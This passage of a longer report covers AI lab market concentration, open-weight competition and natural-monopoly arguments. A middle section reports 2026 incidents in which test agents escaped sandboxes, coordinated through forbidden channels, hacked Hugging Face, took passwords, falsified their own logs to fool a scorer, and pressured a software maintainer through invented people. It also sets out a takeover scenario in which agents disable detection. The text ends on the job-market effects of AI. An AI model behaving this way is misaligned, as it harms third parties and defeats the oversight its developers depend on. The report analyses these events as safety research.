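Economists often measure market concentration by adding up the squares of all firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that this index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years in the market for running language models. The enterprise market looks more concentrated, since the squared shares of the three largest labs alone add up to 2,770 on Menlo Ventures' estimates for the end of 2025.

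The order of the leaders can also change within months. According to You and Bye's figures, Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue run rate, counting only Anthropic and OpenAI, rose from about 30 per cent at the start of 2026 to about 62 per cent by the summer. The comparison is rough because the two may account differently for sales through cloud providers. But OpenAI's run rate also roughly doubled in that time. In a market growing this fast, a lab can take the lead by winning new spending without drawing customers away from its rival.

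The third quarter of 2026 is better evidence that customers respond to quality. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. Mowshowitz attributes this to a period when its models compared less well with rivals' in practical use. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is only about 3 per cent of the revenue it would otherwise have earned, but a company whose customers could not easily leave would have had little reason to give it up.

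Demirer and colleagues studied the market using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models. They found frequent turnover among the leading models and no model that was best for every use. More firms use several models than before, but most still concentrate their use on one, and the pattern looks more like experimentation than lasting use of several suppliers.

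They also found that open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Customers who thought the two equally good and could switch for free would be unlikely to pay ten times as much. Some probably get something that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability on long tasks or a supplier they can hold to account. Others may be paying to avoid the trouble of switching. Only the second group's extra payment is clearly rent extraction, and we can't tell from the price gap alone how much each group contributes to it.

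*Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that models differ in kind as well as in quality, so a more expensive model can still attract many customers. Two of Google's Gemini models brought in new use without obviously taking it from existing models. These differences give each lab some freedom in setting prices, even when customers aren't locked in.

OpenRouter makes switching models look easier than it is for most companies, because its users have chosen a service designed to make models interchangeable. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter carries just under 1 per cent of the market. A bank that has spent a year building agents around Claude would find it harder to switch.

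Willison says that enterprise customers tend to sign year-long deals, which now bind them to API prices. Peterson notes that Anthropic has committed $100 million to training 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to build such systems with customers. The aim is presumably to win more spending on its models. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* raises the possibility that Anthropic could buy its way into other companies' platforms and block competing models there.

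Even large customers can cut back, however. Forrester reports that some organisations already have because of the cost, and The Verge reports that Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences in 2026, partly to save money. Many of Anthropic's large customers reportedly have no long-term contract, and a one-year deal only delays a departure. None of these studies measures the cost of moving a whole set of working agents from one lab to another, and the case for durable rents depends most on that figure.

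### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model limits what a lab can charge for any task the open model can also do. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Larger open models need more powerful machines but do better, and Goldstein and Salib put their lag at about six months.

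On this evidence, a lab's advantage in any given ability is short-lived. But a lab that always stays six months ahead of the free models can always sell abilities they lack. It would be able to charge a premium for years, even though the premium on each model would be temporary. That premium is a rent only if it exceeds the cost of staying ahead, which has so far absorbed most of what the leading labs earn.

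In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that people exaggerate the threat open models pose to frontier labs, because the labs are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance. Customers may therefore see little reason to leave. This helps the labs' sales but doesn't help them overcharge, since they keep customers by lowering prices.

Open models may also become a weaker check on prices. Someone still has to pay for the computers that run them, and Peterson points out that the companies behind them may stop publishing weights as they approach the frontier. Meta has already withheld the weights of Muse Spark. If the main Chinese developers did the same, existing open models would remain available, but they would fall further behind every month.

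### The natural-monopoly argument

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, and Q is the sum of Q₁ and Q₂, the condition is

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the features of such a market. Training a model is expensive but answering one more question is cheap, so the largest supplier has the lowest average cost. More users also bring more data, which makes the model better and attracts still more users. Only a handful of companies now build the best models. Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act before a monopolist becomes strong enough to resist, through measures such as price regulation, public alternatives or support for competitors.

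Goldstein and Salib dispute every step. On fixed costs, they argue that the training bill matters in proportion to the whole market. They describe a lab that spends about $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving customers, and takes in more than $10 billion. If two firms shared that market, each with its own $1 billion model, the total cost would rise from $6 billion to $7 billion. This still meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly, since one firm would be cheaper. But the extra cost is about 17 per cent, and competition could easily be worth that much to customers.

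They add that followers can catch up cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of given quality halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast, they say, a rival could soon have built a second line for a fraction of the price. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends far less can offer something nearly as good. OpenAI said that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million.

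Critics have objected that the DeepSeek figure leaves out the research that made the training run possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's method. But their own trend implies a smaller saving. A cost that halves every eight months falls by only about 40 per cent in six. If the leaders' budgets also grow 3.5-fold a year, the rate Bengio and colleagues reported, then matching the best model of six months ago costs about a third as much as building today's best. A well-funded company can afford that, but a small one probably can't once the leaders are spending billions.

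Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less now because labs improve models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This requires good practice environments, which a lab can build without a large number of users. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became sycophantic. They concede that data from real work could matter again if labs start to train AI for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. This concession may prove important, because a lab whose agents work inside thousands of companies could learn from tasks that no newcomer can observe, if its contracts allow it.

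They answer the point about concentration by citing the industry's history. Google invented the design behind modern language models in 2017 and had more money and computers than anyone, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. At least four companies have had a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years. Because the products differ, some customers will also pay for more than one. This makes a single winner less likely, but three labs with distinct products and loyal customers could still each earn a comfortable margin for a long time.

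Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a limited amount of market power should be removed. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from success. A lab that earns high profits for a few months, until followers catch up, may face about that much competition. On this view, the lab's income is a quasi-rent that pays for the next model, and price controls would slow progress.

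To show where competition could lead, Goldstein and Salib imagine four AI companies in 2045 with $10 trillion of revenue each and profit margins of 1 per cent, like American grocery stores. They offer this as one possibility among many. Peterson, by contrast, calculates that investors need 25 to 40 per cent of revenue as free cash. For the investors to be right, customers would have to pay wide margins for decades. If Goldstein and Salib are right about competition instead, much of the labs' stock-market value will disappear.

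Goldstein and Salib argue convincingly that a monopoly is not inevitable. Their case against a lasting oligopoly of three or four labs is less convincing, because much of their evidence shows leading labs overtaking one another, which can happen even if the leading group is getting no easier to join.

### How a bust could leave fewer firms

Competition could also fail because competitors run out of money. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

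The labs' commitments make this plausible. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Nolan. Peterson cites an earlier Reuters report on at least $518 billion of these obligations, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic can't cancel or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. If customers' spending grew more slowly than expected, a lab would owe the same amount but have less income than it had planned for. A company with profits from another business, such as Google, could survive several bad years that would ruin a lab with only models to sell.

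The surviving labs could then buy a failed lab's data centres and customer contracts cheaply, and take on its staff. If one paid $10 billion for a data centre that cost $40 billion to build, its costs would fall, and with one fewer rival it would have less reason to pass on the saving. A merger of this kind is probably the labs' most direct route to higher prices, short of a law that let them restrain competition together.

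A bust could also help newcomers. The same data centre might go to a start-up that runs open-weight models, and engineers who lost their jobs could found competitors. Who benefits depends largely on who has cash and on whether competition authorities let the largest firms buy. In a crisis, the authorities may feel they have little choice but to approve a sale, because blocking the only buyer could cut off thousands of businesses from the agents they rely on.

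### What would show that rents are lasting

A single profitable quarter or price rise would do little to settle whether the labs can charge far above cost for long. The following observations would be more informative, especially if several supported the same answer for a few years.

| What to watch | With lasting rents | With effective competition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that open-weight models can already do | The labs' existing customers still pay a large premium | The premium shrinks to the value of better service |
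| Falling serving costs | The labs keep most of the saving | Customers get most of it |
| A lab whose models fall behind | It keeps both its customers and its prices | It loses customers or cuts prices |
| Profit after research and training | Well above a normal return, across several generations of models | New models use up most of what old ones earn |
| Renewals | Long-standing customers pay more than new ones for the same service | Both pay about the same |

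Anthropic's third quarter fits the right-hand column on two of these counts, since it cut some prices while its models were under pressure and spent more than it took in. The pause in Zhu's index during early 2026 could be a first sign of the opposite, but only if serving costs kept falling while prices held steady, and posted prices don't show serving costs.

Renewal prices would be the most direct test of lock-in. If a lab offered a new customer a 30 per cent discount and refused it to an equally large customer whose agents already ran on its models, the difference would roughly measure how much more the existing customer pays because it depends on the lab. That figure would need correcting for introductory discounts, which firms also offer in competitive markets. Most enterprise contracts are private, so a competition authority with the power to demand them could learn more about rents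 from a few hundred renewals than outside economists can from published prices.

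## How far recent incidents and tests bear out the fear of losing control

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it the first cyberattack that AI had "conceived, designed, and executed", and wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident. Until then, people arguing about loss of control had relied mostly on theory and on small experiments such as the boat race.

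### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems. In each one, an agent must break into a specified program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code to prove it succeeded. Some of the problems cannot be solved this way, and there were 198 that no OpenAI model had answered correctly before July. OpenAI meant each agent to work in a sandbox, an environment with no route to other agents or the open internet.

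On 8 July an agent with an impossible problem found a way to leave messages where other agents could read them. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. METR estimates that about 700 agents joined the attack, while Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, put the number at 533.

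The agents were trying to pass the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that within four hours they had a way to produce the right code for any problem without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained each code. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. METR found that their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked.

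OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on a simpler motive, looking for solutions online, but agrees that concern about the scorer kept many agents going long after they had the right code. Some agents stopped working on their own problem and gathered passwords and access that might help the group. The theory of instrumental goals predicts this behavior, and a goal as modest as passing a test was enough to produce it.

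Many agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's machines until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Leech and Fraser report that about 50 agents declined to take part, but none alerted a person. Even the attacking agents observed some limits. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

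Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records it studied, and all of these entries were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to deceive the scorer, but a human investigator would have read the same records.

### The damage and the response

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They also took passwords and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that other developers download. If the agents had altered those files, they could have harmed many more companies.

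OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents sooner.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, but they advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline and later rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
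| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts the investigation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

The alert on 19 July came eight days after the intrusion began, and it concerned a different attack. By then agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but it had not switched that monitoring on for these tests.

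Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. It used GLM-5.2 instead, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Dependence on the labs can therefore cause problems besides high prices. A company with no alternative model might have been slower to find out what the agents had done.

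OpenAI shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because agents had bypassed technical controls, coordinated through forbidden channels and taken dangerous actions that no person had directed. It expects that other developers' models, including open ones, will soon be able to do the same.

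### How much outsiders could check

Two METR employees and Greenblatt, who works at the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could examine, agreed on seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from their report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the removals disclosed in the report. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had locked it away.

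Most of the records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR can't rule out that the agents deliberately misled it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that its wish not to discourage labs from inviting outsiders affected some choices about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

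The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards work, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These questions matter most for judging the risk from stronger systems. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the public also can't read the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. METR saw them and says they clearly limited each agent to one flaw in one program.

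### Incidents at other organisations

Other agents had acted against instructions before OpenAI's did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 earlier cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. But no agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. The false records in July went further than these earlier cases.

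The catalogue can't be used to rank companies, because it depends heavily on what they publish. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's own technical documents and only three from an OpenAI post. METR found another 18 in its own tests, and companies supplied the last two anonymously.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. The first two organisations that Anthropic got in touch with had not noticed the break-ins.

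The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

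Anthropic (2026) later disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million records and found no more. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models for explaining away inconvenient evidence and for being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

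The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in late July, after it deliberately gave agents internet access for a hacking exercise. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

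The most informative work on causes is an experiment that Anthropic ran after these incidents. Its researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several publicly available Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

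This result supports the argument that rewarding an imperfect measure can teach the wrong aim. It also goes beyond that argument, because a habit of cheating on training tasks carried over to attacks on third parties. It is partly reassuring because it identifies something developers can repair. In the spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for faults and reinstated them only after fixing them. It admits that some faulty environments still get through.

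### How often models act without permission

The rate of unauthorised actions varies greatly between tests. Anthropic first searched test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, while AISI deliberately allowed internet access and compared seven models. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI found came from one agent's sustained effort, and the institute can't yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

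| Test | Model | Share with unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review of 141,006 runs | Several Claude models | About 1 in 23,500 runs |
| AISI's exercise, with internet access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs |
| AISI's exercise, with internet access | Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs |
| AISI's exercise, with internet access | Five other models | 0 of 44 runs |

These figures measure different things, and none is the rate in ordinary use, but they show that the result depends strongly on the model and the setting. Quoting only Anthropic's first review would make Claude look almost perfectly safe, whereas AISI's exercise alone would make Mythos 5 look reckless.

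A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. Suppose a lab's agents act without permission in 20 per cent of 1,000 tasks, causing 200 incidents. If a better model cuts the rate to 2 per cent but the lab runs 20,000 tasks, there will be 400 incidents.

### What experts expect

Alexander cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it. Most were academics with no ties to an AI company, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for their answers.

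The question combines two outcomes, so a researcher who expects people to live on under the rule of machines can give the same answer as one who expects everybody to die. The wording also affects the answers. In the previous round, in 2023, the share of researchers who answered 10 per cent or more ranged from 38 to 51 per cent across versions of the question. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited to that round replied, and those who did may have been more worried about AI, or more interested in its future, than those who didn't.

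Skill at building AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects on society. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, compared with 3 per cent among the tournament's AI specialists. But a good record on questions that resolve within a year or two may not carry over to a question about 2100. Both the tournament and the survey also predate the agents of 2026.

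Prominent individuals disagree even more widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. Hinton has said 10 to 50 per cent, and LeCun says he isn't worried. With estimates this far apart, an average would mostly depend on who was asked. The researchers in the 2024 survey agreed more about what to do, with 72 per cent wanting AI safety research to have a higher priority.

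### From contained incidents to irreversible harm

The July incidents show that AI agents can cooperate against their instructions and harm outsiders, and that they can do so for days before their developer notices. The claim that stronger systems could do irreversible harm is still an inference.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, makes the strongest case for this fear in a personal essay. She thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to keep a group of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. The group could recruit newer, more capable models and disable the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to agents, the group could gain control of the company's AI development. If governments and armies depended on the company's models by then, the agents might be able to seize power. She writes that, compared with the simple cheating of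 six months earlier, the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to a takeover.

Her most persuasive point is that the July agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been focused on human investigators. They made little effort to hide from people because they were focused on an automatic scorer instead. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of an OpenAI system.

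However, stealing data is much easier than surviving a determined effort to shut agents down. Before July, METR judged a secret deployment that could survive such an effort to be "well beyond" what agents had shown they could do. In July, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its systems. The agents often got in one another's way and wasted days on a check that OpenAI had never switched on. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that they may simply have been trying very hard to complete a task, which would make "rogue agency" a misleading description.

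That objection shows that the agents had no ambition to rule anyone, but Cotra's scenario doesn't require them to start with one. A group of agents could secretly keep itself running just to go on passing tests. The objection about ability is stronger, because each later step in her scenario requires the agents to succeed against people who are looking for them, and mostly nobody was looking for the July agents.

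OpenAI's safeguards are the best practical reason to doubt that the danger will grow as Cotra expects. When OpenAI repeated the hacking tests, adding the instructions and software that its customers get could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. But labs remove some safeguards to test what models can do, and they use new models internally before customers get them. OpenAI's protection failed in July partly because it had not been extended to where it was needed. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, so safeguards that would have worked in July may not work as well on later models.

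Uneventful public use also provides only limited reassurance. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in March that the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so that kind of evidence wasn't available for it.

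Leech and Fraser think the incident is consistent with a narrower explanation, in which severe misbehaviour appears mainly in particular conditions, such as when a task is impossible. If so, developers can prevent much of it by removing impossible tasks from training and testing. But a manager may still ask a deployed agent to meet a deadline or a sales target that no honest method can reach. AISI also saw unauthorised actions in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the problem properly.

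A person can expect more incidents without expecting a takeover. Gary Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, predicts more attacks of this type, but he discusses them alongside child safety, as one of several problems that the industry patches only after harm appears. People with quite different views of the worst case expected an incident like this, so it should change their estimates of that case only modestly.

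Suppose someone gives permanent loss of control a 10 per cent chance. They think an incident like July's had a 90 per cent chance of happening if the world is heading for loss of control, and a 60 per cent chance if it isn't. The incident should raise their estimate to about 14 per cent. Agents that survived a determined attempt to shut them down would be much stronger evidence. If that had a 20 per cent chance of happening in a world heading for loss of control and a 1 per cent chance otherwise, it should raise the same person's estimate from 10 per cent to about 69 per cent.

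The absence of such an event is harder to interpret, because agents that hid well would leave little to report. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders could look for such agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and search their training data. OpenAI's agreement in July did not allow either.

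## What each threat would do to people who work in technology

Cheap AI that does exactly what it is told can still replace people. Job losses therefore count towards either threat only if someone can show that a lab's market power or a failure of control caused them, or that they lead to a loss of control, as Kulveit and colleagues argue.

More productive AI also doesn't always mean fewer jobs. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) treats AI both as synthetic labour that substitutes for people and as a tool that makes skilled people worth more. Which effect is larger depends partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose a company's 100 programmers complete 1,000 projects a year, and AI doubles each programmer's output. If lower prices raise demand to 1,500 projects a year, the company needs only 75 programmers, but if demand rises to 3,000, it needs 150.

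Job loss also needs a different remedy, since neither cheaper models nor a more reliable off switch would give displaced workers their jobs back. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". He wants mandatory tests of powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, but proposes separate measures for jobs, such as wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work.

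### What the employment data show

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to the report, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers were people employers had never hired, rather than people who had lost a job.

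The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If the true path were 2 per cent below that trend, the shortfall would be about 830,000. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) also lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as possible causes of the shortfall. The white-collar work it covers is much broader than technology and includes finance, insurance and business services.

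*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, uses records from the payroll company ADP to track 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, and compares 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed two fifths of occupations with people of the same age in the rest. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed group and grew by about 10 per cent in the other. The exposed group was therefore 19 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace with the other (89 divided by 110 is 0.81). About half of that gap is due to growth in the other group.

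Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible. The gap widened from 15 per cent in July 2025, long after interest rates had peaked. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. It also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so a slump in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation.

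But they don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, and exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. According to the summary they published with the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), this difference comes mostly from education, health care and public administration, so it probably casts less doubt on the result for technology.

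Figures for software developers look similar. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20 per cent since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms had risen 6 to 12 per cent. The Index probably relies on the same payroll records, so it adds little independent support. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, provides stronger independent evidence. It found that among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 per cent, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying sectors.

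Other evidence is more reassuring. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the asset manager Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found no detectable effect on employment where people used AI most, but a 6.7 per cent decline in real wage growth. Top earners, who include many software engineers, showed no significant effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead found fewer jobs and little change in base pay. An average across all ages could easily hide a fall in employment among the young, which may explain part of the disagreement. In Norway, however, private-sector records up to February 2026 show almost no difference in growth between the most and least exposed occupations, and no clear decline among young workers.

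Other evidence from employers is more encouraging. Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters by the Strada Institute for the Future of Work. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46 per cent said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025, and 13 per cent said they had reduced it. These percentages are shares of employers, not jobs, so one large company's cuts could outweigh increases at many small ones. Companies that are growing may also be more likely to try AI.

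Experienced developers seem to have done better than beginners. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026), by the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, reports that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to about $148,000. Figures from the job site Indeed, reported in CFi.CN's *AI工具后软件开发岗位反弹 招聘增近15%* (2026), show that US advertisements for software developers rose nearly 15 per cent between February 2025 and July 2026, while all job advertisements fell 7 per cent. Most of the recent developer advertisements were for senior posts, and the total was still about 27.5 per cent below its level before the pandemic. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) reports that demand for engineers had stalled by November.

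Job advertisements are a weak guide to hiring, because generative AI may lead employers to post jobs they are less serious about filling. Overall, the American data make it fairly clear that people starting out in occupations exposed to AI face a harder job market, but how much of this is due to AI remains uncertain. None of these studies tests whether high AI prices or loss of control of AI contributed.

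### How much of the work AI does

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code by June 2026. The share was more than 90 per cent in September, according to Infobae ("Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...", October 2026). This does not mean that Anthropic needs only a tenth of its engineers.

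Suppose an engineer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI takes over 90 per cent of that, freeing 10.8 hours. If checking the AI's code takes 4 hours, the net saving is 6.8 hours, or 17 per cent of the week. The saving grows if AI also takes over testing and design, and it disappears if the code needs a lot of repair. Anthropic is an unusual employer because it can use its own models without paying another lab's markup.

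### How higher prices reach a team's budget

Most other companies have to pay the lab's price. Suppose ten engineers cost their employer $2 million a year and their AI tools cost $200,000. The tools then cost about $1,670 a month for each engineer, somewhat more than the $1,200 worth of tokens that Willison used in 30 days. If the price of the tools doubles, the employer must find another $200,000, the cost of one engineer.

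The manager could avoid dismissing anyone by having the team use the tools less, moving to a cheaper model or accepting a lower profit. But AI spending is now large enough to compete with salaries. The consultancy Thoughtworks describes teams that used to pay a flat $20 a month per developer, or $2,400 a year for ten people, and few managers would have cut a job if that bill had doubled.

The engineers in this example need the tools to do their work. A price rise can have the opposite effect when AI could do the work instead of them. If agents can replace an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, the employer's choice between the engineer and the agents depends on what the agents cost.

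| Yearly price of agents that can do one engineer's work | What the employer does | Who gets the saving |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000, close to cost | Replaces the engineer | The employer keeps $170,000, or passes some on to customers |
| $190,000 | Replaces the engineer | The employer keeps $10,000, and most of the rest goes to the lab |
| $240,000 | Keeps the engineer | There is no saving |

If AI agents are priced high enough, engineers keep their jobs, so an end to overcharging could speed up the replacement of staff. But a lab with market power has little reason to price its agents that high and would rather charge slightly less than an engineer's salary. The engineer then loses the job, as in a competitive market, but the employer saves too little to cut its own prices, so the extra demand that might have created new programming jobs doesn't appear. This can be worse for workers than either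 a competitive price or one high enough to protect their jobs.

A lab can't usually set a separate price for every job. If it charges every customer $190,000, an employer in a country where engineers cost $80,000 will keep them. High prices would therefore tend to slow the replacement of workers most where wages are low and where agents do the work only slightly better than people.

Software companies that put AI into their products face the same bills. Traditional software cost almost nothing to supply to one more customer, but an AI feature uses computing power every time someone asks it a question. Asia Times cites a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which companies building AI products expected gross margins of about 52 per cent, compared with the usual 70 to 80 per cent for software. That leaves about $52 of every $100 in sales for salaries and everything else, instead of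 at least $70. The survey doesn't show how much of the difference is rent, because even a lab that sold at cost would have to charge for computing.

Staff at a start-up are even more exposed. If its supplier launches a competing product or cuts off its access, they can lose their jobs, and the shares they accepted in place of higher pay can become worthless. Some start-ups can protect themselves by switching models. Cursor, for example, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one.

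Lab employees may gain from the same prices. At Anthropic's first-day value of roughly $1.75 trillion, an employee who owned 0.001% of the company held shares worth $17.5 million. If competition removed the high profits that investors expect, those shares would lose value and customers would pay less.

### What happens to skills
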